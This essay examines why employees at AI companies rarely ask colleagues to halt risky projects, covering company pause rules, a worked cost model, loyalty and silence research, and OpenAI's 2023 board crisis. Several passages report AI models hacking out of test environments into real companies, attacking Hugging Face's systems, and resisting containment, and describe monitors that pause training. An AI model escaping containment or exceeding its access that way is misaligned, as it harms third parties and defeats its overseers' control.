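# Social obstacles to halting colleagues' AI projects on safety grounds

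## What it means to ask colleagues to stop an AI project

A request to stop is an appeal to the people who run a project to end, postpone or change it because it may be unsafe. In companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), the people who make and receive the request usually share an office and a deadline, and often a manager. The objector is the person who thinks the project should stop, even if they never say so. The project owner is the colleague or team whose work would stop.

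Many people who object to an AI project never ask their colleagues to stop it, and others ask and are refused. Sometimes this is because the project is safe enough. But often the obstacles are social and have nothing to do with danger. The objector may like the project owner, dread the conversation, be unable to face discarding months of a friend's work, or fear for their own position. Few researchers have studied these obstacles directly inside AI companies, and most of the experiments come from other workplaces.

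### How a project runs and who can halt it

A new model starts as a research idea, such as a different training method or a new data source. Researchers first try it at small scale, where dropping it costs little and only requires a manager to say so. If the idea works, the company commits to a training run, the long, costly computation that produces or improves an AI model. The run may include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before the company decides whether to release it.

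Real projects are less orderly than that. Most large developers have published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or pauses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation organisation METR, lists tests before release, during training and after release, along with commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before the safeguards are ready.

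Many models also never reach release. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, told Axios that it routinely trains and tests exploratory versions it does not intend to sell. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff were using one of these heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to offer it to anyone else. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, now sorts its safeguards by research, internal deployment and external deployment in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Someone who waits for the release meeting to raise a concern may therefore never get to raise it, even though the company is already using the model.

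Quite a few people can halt a training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an automated monitor that pages the safety, security and research teams when a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. By November 2026, OpenAI could cut off a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of the order, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Getting someone to give the order takes longer, at least when the alarm comes from a worried colleague rather than a monitor.

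Company leaders make the bigger decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development for a model that reaches the "Critical" level of capability, regardless of release plans. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Similarly, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on the development or release plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and a separate body of trustees. Anthropic needs explicit approval from both bodies only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models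 already pose.

These are the companies' own accounts of their rules, and a rule about who may halt a run is little evidence of how readily anyone does. OpenAI provides at least one clear recent example of a halt. In August 2026 it disclosed that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and that its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. By 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* was describing how the company had resumed frontier training with stronger defences. So a big AI company can stop even when doing so sets it back considerably. But OpenAI attributed the slowdown to an attack by its models on the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and to early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking ability. The statement doesn't mention a request from any employee.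 It is much easier to halt a run after a break-in than because a colleague has a bad feeling about a run planned for next month.

OpenAI has since moved towards requiring the project owner to justify continuing. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full "safety cases", the evidence-based arguments about risk used in other safety-critical industries, as an aspiration for now.

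### What counts as a social obstacle

A social obstacle is anything in the relations between people that makes an objector less likely to ask for a halt, or a project owner less likely to agree, but has no bearing on whether the project is safe. A rough test is to imagine the same warning coming from a stranger with no past or future on the team, with the evidence and financial stakes unchanged. If the stranger would have spoken up where the colleague kept quiet, or the project owner would have listened to one but not the other, the obstacle was social.

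Commercial pressure mostly fails this test. Fortune (2026) quoted an AI researcher, Marks, who said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic has included a version of this reasoning in its policy. In February 2026 Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research, and that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors raced ahead. The policy's safety argument for the change is that if one developer paused and the rest did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument may be wrong, but its strength doesn't depend on the relationships between colleagues. In practice, though, a project owner who doesn't want to stop can also cite competitors, and it is hard to tell from outside which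 reason is behind the decision.

A request to stop goes to the people running the project, whereas a whistleblower takes the concern outside the company, to the press, a regulator or the public. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026 and then warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In the post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted, he also wrote of executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press: "I hear the same people express fear privately." Expressing fear privately is also different from asking colleagues to stop, because a researcher can tell friends over lunch that the whole enterprise frightens them without ever asking a specific colleague to postpone a specific run.

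The remaining thing to separate out is honest disagreement about the risk, and that is easier with numbers.

### Ana and Ben

Take an invented case. Ana and Ben work at the same AI company. Ben has spent eight months preparing a training run. Ana thinks the run has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost $200 million, so the expected loss is $20 million. Stopping would avert half of it (the other half remains because, say, some later project could cause the same accident). Stopping would also cost $4 million in wasted preparation and delay. The sum for the company is

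0.1 × 0.5 × $200 million = $10 million, against a cost of $4 million.

The company comes out $6 million ahead by stopping, so it should stop.

Ben may not accept the 10% estimate. If he thinks the chance is 2%, stopping averts only $2 million of expected loss and costs $4 million, so by his estimate he is right to carry on. Stopping is worth the cost only if the chance is above 4%. Whether it is above 4% is a factual question that more tests might settle, and Ben can refuse to stop because he disagrees about the answer, without any social obstacle.

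Now suppose that Ben would come round to 10% if he saw what Ana has seen. She may still say nothing, because she is not doing the company's sum. She is doing her own, and she speaks only if

q × v > s,

where q is the chance that asking works, v is what success would be worth to her, and s is what asking costs her, all of it: the strained friendship, the awful half hour, the reputation for being difficult. The units are whatever Ana cares about, not dollars. Say q = 0.2, v = 10 and s = 3. Then q × v = 2, which is less than 3, and she keeps quiet.

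The $200 million affects the second calculation only through v. A larger accident would trouble Ana more, though hardly in proportion to its size, and she bears all of s whether or not the accident would have happened. A request with a one-in-five chance of winning a $6 million gain is worth $1.2 million to the company. The company forgoes that amount when Ana stays silent because speaking would leave her one unit worse off.

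Fairly small changes would lead her to speak. If q rises to 0.4, then q × v = 4, which is more than 3, and she speaks. If q stays at 0.2 but s falls to 1, she also speaks, because 2 is more than 1. These numbers are illustrative, not measured, but they show how a remedy could work. A company has little influence over how much Ana cares, so remedies work by raising q or lowering s. Giving her the power to halt the run herself would raise q, because she would no longer need to persuade Ben. Protecting her from retaliation would lower s. Anthropic promises such protection to staff who report possible breaches of its scaling policy, and lets them report anonymously. But that channel is for breaches, and Ana may be worried about Ben's run even if it complies with the policy.

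Both q and s are also Ana's estimates. She can be wrong about them, and she won't find out by staying silent.

Whom Ana asks matters too. Ben is her peer, so she can only try to persuade him, and she will sit across from him tomorrow whether or not he agrees. Their manager can halt the run, so going to the manager should raise q. But it also means going over Ben's head, and the manager has a say in Ana's next promotion. If Ana were Ben's boss, q would be close to 1, because Ben would probably take her request for an order. He might, though, comply without telling her something he knows that would have changed her mind. And s would be smaller but not zero, since most people would still put off telling someone who works for them that eight months of preparation are being shelved.

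### Two early accounts of the problem

*Preparing for "The Talk" with AI projects* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) describes asking colleagues to stop as a single decisive conversation. Kokotajlo expected that at least one AI project would eventually have to choose between deploying or enlarging a powerful system and holding back to do more safety research, and that most people in the room would know or care too little about the risk. Someone would say that the classic worries did not apply to the new design, or would point to amateur safety measures already in place. He wanted the conversation to end in a delay rather than "Nah, we're probably fine, let's push ahead." He thought even a month's delay would be worth a lot, because serious people would be paying attention by then and would have better evidence. He guessed that it would add 10% to the total amount of safety and policy work, adjusted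 for quality.

Kokotajlo presented that 10% as a guess, and a commenter disputed whether delay would always help. He proposed finding people who already understood the risk and were likely to be in the room, then preparing them through rehearsal and with standard lists of known safety problems and strategies, which they could use to check a project owner's reassurances. In Ana's terms, nearly all of this affects q. He wrote mainly about an objector who already intends to speak and needs better answers, and much less about one who has the answers but likes Ben too much to use them.

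In 2020 Kokotajlo added that AI projects faced such choices all the time, but that the choices were not important because no system was capable of escaping and doing something terrible. That qualification is now hard to defend. By September 2026 Marks, in the remarks that Fortune quoted, pointed to models from several developers that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies without being instructed to.

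Raymond Arnold's *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* (2023) located the difficulty of stopping a project in the company rather than in the conversation between colleagues. A popular plan at AI companies at the time was to use weak AI to learn how to control stronger AI, increase the AI's power step by step, and pause if the next step looked too dangerous. People argued at length about whether the technical steps would work, but Arnold complained that the pause was usually an unstated assumption. He argued that the plan was meaningful only if an indefinite pause was a real possibility at every step and everyone with any power, including engineers, treated being ready to stop as one of their primary jobs. Otherwise, in his view, a team's plan was in effect to build the technology and cause a catastrophe.

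He gave several reasons why companies would find this hard. Staff who do not believe in the risk will get around the procedures. The signs that it is time to pause are subtle, and nobody wants to see them. Projects have inertia, and a pause leaves people idle. Researchers who disagree can quit and carry on somewhere less careful. He had also watched managers put off decisions "even though we knew what the right thing to do was", because the conversations felt awkward and tense. Bosses face a version of Ana's problem too, which suggests that authority over a project does not reduce s to zero.

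Arnold concluded that an AI company needed to make this kind of readiness one of its top three priorities, while the people he talked to seemed to put it in their top seven. He relied on experience rather than a study: about a decade of trying to change how groups behave, a conversation with a former biology laboratory worker who described staff doing the least safety work they could get away with, and a report from an Iowa hospital group that took eight years to reduce its serious accidents. He wasn't sure he believed the hospitals' figures, and he admitted that he might not be able to argue persuasively for the top-three claim. Still, the hospitals reportedly needed eight years even though hospitals see their failures quickly and everyone who works in one wants the patients to live, and Arnold knew people who expected human-level AI sooner than that.

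### The debate in late 2026

People inside Anthropic and OpenAI are already debating whether to train any more models, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report published on 24 November and based on more than two dozen sources. The report says many employees of the two companies no longer believe that their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The sources said these models have been difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use.

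In reply, OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company may hold back even when doing so is costly. The spokesperson added that the company had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

Employees told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These complaints are about commercial pressure and judgment of the risk, not friendship or embarrassment, so the article isn't evidence that social obstacles are what keeps the training runs going. The debate it describes is also about whether the industry as a whole should go on. An employee who argues that nobody should train the next model takes a risk but doesn't single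 out a colleague, whereas Ana has to name Ben's run. Mills doesn't say how many of the worried employees have objected to a particular colleague's project.

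## Friendship and loyalty within the team

Suppose Ana and Ben are friends. They joined the company in the same month, and most of the people Ana eats lunch with are Ben's friends too. Loyalty to colleagues means giving their wishes and interests extra weight because of the relationship. That loyalty alone could keep Ana from asking Ben to stop his project.

Most obviously, Ana may not want to hurt Ben by telling him to shelve a run he has put eight months into. That adds to s, the downside of asking, even if Ben would soon forgive her. She may also fear losing other friends, since the ones they share might take his side. A company can promise not to punish her for objecting, but it can't protect her friendships.

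Ana may also trust Ben's judgement so readily that she never considers speaking up. In the earlier example, stopping the run was justified only if the chance of an accident was above 4%. Ana's estimate was 10% and Ben's was 2%. If she weights the two equally, she arrives at 6% and still thinks the run should stop. If she gives Ben's estimate four times the weight of her own because he is her friend, she arrives at 3.6% and no longer thinks so. Protecting her from retaliation would make no difference, because she would feel reassured and have no concern to raise.

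Some of that trust may be deserved. If Ben is usually right about this sort of thing, Ana should move towards his estimate. Her trust is a social obstacle only to the extent that she gives his view more weight than she would give the view of a stranger with the same record.

### Experiments on reporting a friend

Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, measured how much closeness protects someone who has done wrong. They ran five online studies, each with between 83 and 157 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In three of the studies, participants imagined witnessing seven offences, from taking $1 out of a restaurant's tip jar to fatally stabbing a shop owner. For each offence they rated how likely they would be to report the culprit, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely), if it were a stranger,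 an acquaintance, a close friend or a close relative. The average ratings were:

| Culprit | Study 1 (83 people) | Study 2a (142 people) | Study 2b (151 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 5.32 | 5.42 | 5.23 |
| Acquaintance | 5.02 | 5.16 | 4.89 |
| Close friend | 4.48 | 4.31 | 4.09 |
| Close relative | 4.27 | 4.00 | 3.74 |

Participants were about one point more lenient toward a close friend than toward a stranger. The effect was consistent but not overwhelming, and the average rating for a friend stayed just above the middle of the scale. Participants rated all four relationships for each offence, which may have encouraged them to contrast the relationships.

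The psychologists' explanation was that reporting someone pits fairness against loyalty. In the first study, people who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing to report, with a modest correlation of 0.28. Neither value alone predicted this willingness, so it seemed to depend on which one a person put first.

They then tried to change people's priorities. Half the participants in Study 2a wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, and half wrote the reverse. The fairness group then averaged 4.98 for willingness to report, against 4.47 for the loyalty group. The essays made almost no difference when the culprit was a stranger (5.48 against 5.37), but made a substantial difference when it was a close friend (4.65 against 3.96). Study 2b presented the essays and the questions as two unrelated studies, in case participants had guessed what the experimenters wanted.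 The overall averages were closer, at 4.67 and 4.30, and the evidence that the effect depended on closeness became borderline.

The findings above concern imagined offences, but in the third study 135 people recalled a real occasion when someone they knew had done wrong and they either had or hadn't reported it. On a ten-point scale, those who reported it rated fairness 7.98 and loyalty 4.72 as motives, while those who kept quiet rated fairness 4.51 and loyalty 7.55. But coders found that loyalty played a part in only 36 of the 74 written accounts of keeping quiet. Loyalty is a flattering reason for having done nothing, and some people may have thought of it only when they saw it on the questionnaire.

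The last study came closest to a workplace. Participants wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among Mechanical Turk workers, then saw shoddy work that the experimenters attributed to a previous participant. They rated whether that person had broken the rules and whether to block them from future studies. The fairness group averaged 4.36 and the loyalty group 3.72. So a few minutes of writing about loyalty rather than fairness made people more lenient toward a stranger they would never meet, although reporting also had no downside for them.

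Ana's situation differs from those in the experiments because Ben has done nothing wrong. He has planned something that she thinks is too dangerous, and he may honestly disagree. She can also go to Ben himself, whereas the experiments were about reporting people to an authority. Waytz and colleagues left confronting the offender directly to future research. Going to Ben is less of a betrayal, so it would be a mistake to assume that the one-point gap also applies to requests to stop. The gap seems more relevant to whether Ana goes to their manager.

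Willingness to report the stabbing was around 6 or higher in both essay groups, in both studies, which suggests that loyalty may give way when the stakes are high enough. But a stabbing is a certain harm with an obvious culprit, and people may respond differently to a 10% chance of an accident next month. Reviews of the wider whistleblowing research have also found inconsistent links between people's moral values and whether they report, so the essay studies are better evidence that loyalty can matter than of how much it does in a real company.

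Loyalty to the company or the public can also lead an employee to report wrongdoing, and Waytz and colleagues suggested presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty". Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers trade one loyalty against another, as well as loyalty against fairness. They propose that drawing employees' attention to the wider groups they belong to could remove some of the barriers to reporting. On this view, Ana can care just as much about Ben, but she needs to keep the rest of the company in mind when she thinks about him.

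Her fear for her circle has some basis too. In a review of the research, Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015) noted that people who took part in questionable behaviour often denigrate those who speak out against it. They also cited experiments in which groups became more cooperative when people had the chance to blow the whistle. A group can therefore benefit from having members who object and still treat them badly.

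### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

The most closely documented clash of loyalties at an AI company took place at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, helped to organise the dismissal and then joined the campaign to reverse it. Much of what follows comes from his sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge then dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case wasn't about whether the board was right to fire Altman.

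Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he wrote a 52-page document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. But OpenAI's current chairman, Bret Taylor, testified that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors.

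Sutskever spent that year waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", he said in a deposition in October 2025. He said that removing Altman had not been feasible until several directors left. In Ana's terms, he thought the directors' friendship with Altman had pushed q close to zero. He also kept the document from Altman, because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions disappear.

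Trust between colleagues shaped the document. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever testified that he fully believed what she told him. He included secondhand stories about Altman and others, and said it had not occurred to him to check them with the people involved. He has since said that he learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". Too much trust leads to silence in the example of Ana and Ben, but by Sutskever's own account, trust in a colleague led him to make a serious accusation on evidence he should have examined further. Someone who hears from a friend that another team's project is dangerous could make the same mistake.

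He also misjudged the staff, expecting them not to feel strongly either way. Instead they streamed out of the office, gave up their Thanksgiving plans and gathered at homes around the Bay Area to decide what to do, according to Greg Brockman in *OpenAI's president talks about the 5 chaotic days after Sam Altman's firing*. Brockman, the company's president, had resigned as soon as the board removed him as its chairman. About 95% of employees signed a petition demanding that the board reinstate Altman and Brockman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, offered to hire everyone. By 20 November, Sutskever was saying that he "deeply regrets" his role and threatening to quit unless the board resigned (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023, *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*).

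Sutskever explained his reversal as a way to save the company. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified (quoted in Hemmadi, 2026). He also told the court that he felt he had put his life into OpenAI. This is a kind of loyalty to an institution he had helped to build, and it doesn't require any change of mind about Altman. Friendship may also have played a part, since Brockman has said that he and Sutskever were "joined at the hip" before the dismissal, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. If Sutskever hoped to save the friendships, he didn't succeed. A lawyer for OpenAI said in court that he had been estranged from Brockman and Altman ever since, despite attempts to repair the relationships.

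Money is an obvious rival explanation. By May 2026 Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion and Brockman's about $30 billion. Those valuations are from much later, and Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity on the weekend after the dismissal, though he would probably have said so even if he had been. Money could also explain the petition, since any employee with shares had a reason to want the company to survive, whatever they felt about Altman. And once Microsoft had offered everyone a job, threatening to resign was much less risky than it would normally be.

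The board also handled the dismissal badly. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he "never got clarity" about the lack of candour behind it. Sutskever himself criticised the other directors for rushing, being inexperienced and accepting poor legal advice. Staff who heard no convincing reason for the dismissal could oppose it without any special loyalty to their chief executive.

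Others may simply have thought that the board was wrong. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Helen Toner, one of the directors, replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but at the time he definitely did not. Two people with no feelings about Altman could disagree in this way about what the company is for.

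We can't separate these motives using the petition. Some people presumably signed out of affection for Altman and some for the money, and once nearly everyone else had signed, some may have signed to avoid being among the few who hadn't. I suspect all of these mattered, but nobody has shown how much each did.

The crisis also doesn't fit well with the psychologist Irving Janis's theory of groupthink, in which members of a close-knit group value agreement so much that they stop examining their plans. Sutskever testified that before their discussions about Altman he had not often dealt with Toner or with Tasha McCauley, another director, and that he saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as there were board meetings. The directors still rushed the decision and, as far as he knew, didn't speak to the witnesses his document recommended. A single board can't refute Janis, but this one shows that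 a group can skip such checks even when its members aren't friends.

This was mainly a dispute about who should lead OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the board acted on "a pattern of behavior" relating to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than on any single cause. Sutskever did connect this to safety, since he thought Altman's conduct was not conducive to creating safe AI that could match human abilities. But the board was not asking anyone to halt a training run. Removing a well-liked chief executive threatens far more relationships than postponing Ben's run would, so Ana probably has less to fear than the reaction at OpenAI suggests.

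### Friends in the companies and in the safety community

Many of the people who worry most about AI know the people who build it. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace collected reasons that people in the AI safety community had given her for not trying to slow AI down. One, which she took from a post by the writer Scott Alexander, was that campaigning for slower progress would mean "defecting" against the people who advance AI, who are good friends of the safety community. This friendship was supposed to help ensure that AI companies took safety seriously.

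Grace also listed motives she thought people would be less willing to endorse. One was that it is uncomfortable to contemplate anything that puts you in conflict with other people. Another was that trying to impede someone else's project feels adversarial, and can seem to need a stronger justification than working on your own. She thought such concerns might help explain what looked to her like a near-taboo on the subject. She was describing conversations in her own part of the community in 2022, and acknowledged that other people's experience might differ. She was also writing about slowing AI in general. But if people were reluctant to argue against a whole field because they had friends in it, objecting to one friend's project was presumably no easier.

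Ties to a competitor can include family and funders. During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and about the marriage between Holden Karnofsky, who had been associated with that funder, and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. The lawyer also asked about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, made the weekend after Altman's dismissal. Sutskever recalled that Toner was the director who supported it most. This testimony shows how easily an opponent can raise the question of loyalty, though it is not evidence that Toner acted out of loyalty to friends at Anthropic. An objector with friends at a competitor may have to answer that question before anyone discusses the risk.

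Social ties don't always prevent blunt criticism. The blogger lovkush describes a house party at which the host, who works on AI safety, was telling a guest that it was evil to do capabilities research (work on making models more powerful) at a leading AI company. The guest turned out to do such research at Anthropic. The host later clarified that they had called the work evil, not the people. The guest took it well, which lovkush put down partly to temperament and partly to having already spent time among safety advocates.

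But the criticism didn't lead to much. The researcher said that going through the standard arguments again would be a poor use of the evening. When lovkush proposed a conversation every six months about whether to stay at Anthropic, the researcher objected that it would feel like an inquisition. Lovkush offered to hold it one to one, on the researcher's terms, and felt that the objections had run out. The researcher also agreed that AI could cause human extinction within decades. The two parted without exchanging contact details. This is one party, and lovkush admits to a very shaky memory of it. But it suggests that people in a community can be comfortable with harsh criticism of their industry, perhaps because they have all heard it before, and still feel attacked by a regular conversation about their own work.

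### When friendship makes asking easier

Friendship can make it harder to ask a colleague to halt a project, but it can also make the request more likely to succeed. Ben knows that his friend Ana isn't after his job and doesn't enjoy raising alarms, so he might hear worry in a request that would sound like an accusation from a stranger.

Suppose success would be worth 10 to the objector, as before. A stranger has a 5% chance of persuading Ben and would lose 1 by speaking up, so q × v = 0.5, which is less than 1, and the stranger keeps quiet. Ana would still lose 3, so she speaks if Ben's trust gives her a 40% chance of persuading him, but not if it gives her a 20% chance. Whether she keeps quiet because of the friendship depends on how much it raises her chance of success compared with her loss. Friendship may also raise v, since a friend has an extra reason to care about an accident that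 Ben would have to live with having caused.

Some safety researchers inside AI companies similarly think they can do more by staying on good terms with decision-makers than by publicly denouncing the whole enterprise, which might lead senior colleagues to see safety staff as troublemakers. They consider speaking frankly inside the company safer and more effective. A former OpenAI employee who used to agree now thinks this kind of influence achieves little in the long run and may strengthen the taboo on speaking honestly, because almost everyone takes their cue from everyone else.

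Both sides are mostly reasoning from experience, and the answer probably varies with the person and the company. The conversation at Lovkush's party slightly supports the gentler approach, since even the friend who made the remark about evil agreed that calling people evil doesn't really change their minds. But good relations only help if Ana eventually uses them. If she stays close to Ben for years so that he will listen when it matters, but decides each time that the run is too small to risk the friendship over, she will not have influenced any of them.

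## Awkwardness and silence

Ana could keep quiet even if she and Ben weren't friends and nobody would punish her for speaking. She may dread giving him bad news, or not want a reputation for being difficult. Either motive would lead to employee silence, which is knowingly withholding a concern from people who could act on it. She may also see that none of her colleagues seems worried and decide that she has misjudged the risk. This isn't strictly employee silence, because by then she has little concern left to withhold.

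### Reluctance to deliver bad news

People tend to delay, soften or withhold unwelcome information, even when they did nothing to cause it. The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping mum about undesirable messages. In their 1970 experiment, participants learned that someone else needed to phone home about either good or bad news, and they passed on the good news more readily. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, Rosen and Tesser designed the experiment to isolate the effect of the news being bad. They excluded other reasons for keeping quiet, such as how the recipient had previously treated the messenger, any working relationship between them, and obvious rewards or punishments for delivering the message.

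Ana's task is harder than passing on a phone message because the bad news is her own opinion, Ben can argue with it, and she may turn out to be wrong.

Psychologists disagree about whether people hesitate to share bad news to protect themselves or the recipient. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) tested these two explanations by comparing close friends with strangers. An experiment of this kind with 165 pairs of women found reluctance between both friends and strangers, with no reliable difference. The results were better explained by messengers' concern for how they would look than by concern for the recipient's feelings. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation* describes a later experiment, with 309 participants, that favored concern for the recipient. Messengers were just as reluctant by text message or email as face to face, and their reluctance was consistent with a private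 fear of distressing the recipient. Someone who hesitates to tell a colleague that their project should stop may well feel both concerns.

Reluctance sometimes shows up only as delay. In two experiments, people paused before giving a stranger bad news, partly out of politeness and, in one experiment, partly to plan their words. A pause of a few seconds is harmless in a laboratory, but Ana may sincerely intend to tell Ben once she has worked out how to say it, and the run may start before she has.

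Ana may tell many of her colleagues about her concerns with the run before she tells Ben. Tesser and Rosen noted in 1975 that people pass bad news to uninvolved third parties more readily than to the person it concerns.

### Fear of becoming "the troublemaker"

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) asked 40 full-time employees what they had kept from their bosses and why. The employees worked in industries that included consulting, financial services, pharmaceuticals and advertising. Thirty-four (85%) said that at least once they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with someone above them. About half were generally comfortable speaking up, 23% were definitely not, and the rest could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects.

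The topic people most often felt unable to raise was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%). Next came problems with how the organisation worked or ideas for improving it (35%), pay (27.5%), disagreement with company policies or decisions (22.5%), ethics or fairness (20%), their own careers (20%), harassment or abuse (17.5%) and conflict with a co-worker (15%). Ben may well hear a warning about his run as a comment on his competence, whatever Ana means by it. However, most of the people who could speak about only some subjects said they could discuss specific tasks and projects but not wider organisational problems. That is mildly encouraging for Ana, whose concern is about a specific project.

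The interviewees gave these reasons for keeping quiet:

| Reason | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" or "tattletale" | 30% |
| Hierarchical or unsupportive organisation | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would make no difference | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
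| Not wanting to upset, embarrass or harm someone else | 20% |
| Distant or unsupportive supervisor | 20% |

Most people gave more than one reason. Twelve feared a label and nine feared retaliation, a difference small enough that another 40 interviews could easily reverse the order. The safer conclusion is that many feared losses that a ban on retaliation wouldn't prevent. A woman at a consulting firm said her worry wasn't promotion but "will I become an outcast in the family?"

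Being labeled a troublemaker can do Ana a lot of harm even if nobody sets out to punish her. Colleagues may hear her ordinary questions in meetings as attacks, and may tell her less and help her less. Her work then gets worse, which gives them another reason to leave her out. Milliken and colleagues inferred this sequence from interviewees' fears and earlier research on labels, and called it speculative. If the sequence is right, warning Ben would also make Ana less likely to persuade anyone next time.

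The study recruited its interviewees through four part-time MBA classes at one university, and most were fairly young and inexperienced. They talked about superiors, so we can't infer from the 85% how many people would keep quiet with a peer like Ben. The figure also includes anyone who had kept quiet even once, so it doesn't measure the share of concerns that go unspoken. The interviewees also relied on memory. The researchers thought MBA students would rather appear outspoken, which would make the true figure higher.

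Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 said that colleagues knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. One said, "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up." Telling these people that others shared their concern would not have helped, because they already knew.

### When everyone else looks calm

In other groups, people don't know that their colleagues are worried too. In this situation, called pluralistic ignorance, each member worries privately but takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

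Suppose five people, including Ana, have looked at Ben's plans, and each privately puts the chance of an accident at 10%. Each looks relaxed, so the others guess that person's estimate is 2%. If each of them averages their own 10% with the four estimates they think the others hold, they get (10 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 3.6%. That is below the 4% at which stopping is worthwhile, so all five are content to carry on. If they had shared their real estimates, all five would have wanted to stop.

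The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. When three students who didn't know about the experiment sat together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups (three of eight), according to *Bystander Apathy*, a post by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If each of the three had decided independently and had been as likely to act as a student alone, at least one would have reported it about 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³).

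Latané and Darley also put single students in the room with two actors who had been told to ignore the smoke. Only one student in ten reported it. The other nine stayed for the full six minutes, coughing and rubbing their eyes while "doggedly working on their questionnaires", as the experimenters put it (quoted in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*). This result is more dramatic than the one from groups of three real participants, but perhaps less worrying. It is fairly sensible to take some reassurance from two people who seem sure that all is well, whereas nobody in the groups of real participants had any grounds for being sure.

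The students who stayed in the room told the experimenters afterwards that they hadn't thought there was a fire. They suggested steam, air-conditioning vapour and, in two cases, a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all of them said they had paid little or no attention to the other people in the room. Ana might also not notice how the people around her affected her judgment, and remember only deciding that the evidence against Ben's run was weak.

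People in a group may also hold back because each hopes someone else will go first and take the consequences, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In another experiment by Darley and Latané, participants heard a person having what sounded like a severe seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they thought four others could hear it too. Participants couldn't see the others or be seen by them, so they couldn't have been misled by calm faces or embarrassed at being watched. Similarly, Ana might be sure that the run is dangerous, know that her colleagues agree, and assume that one of them will talk to Ben.

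### Do people need a fire alarm?

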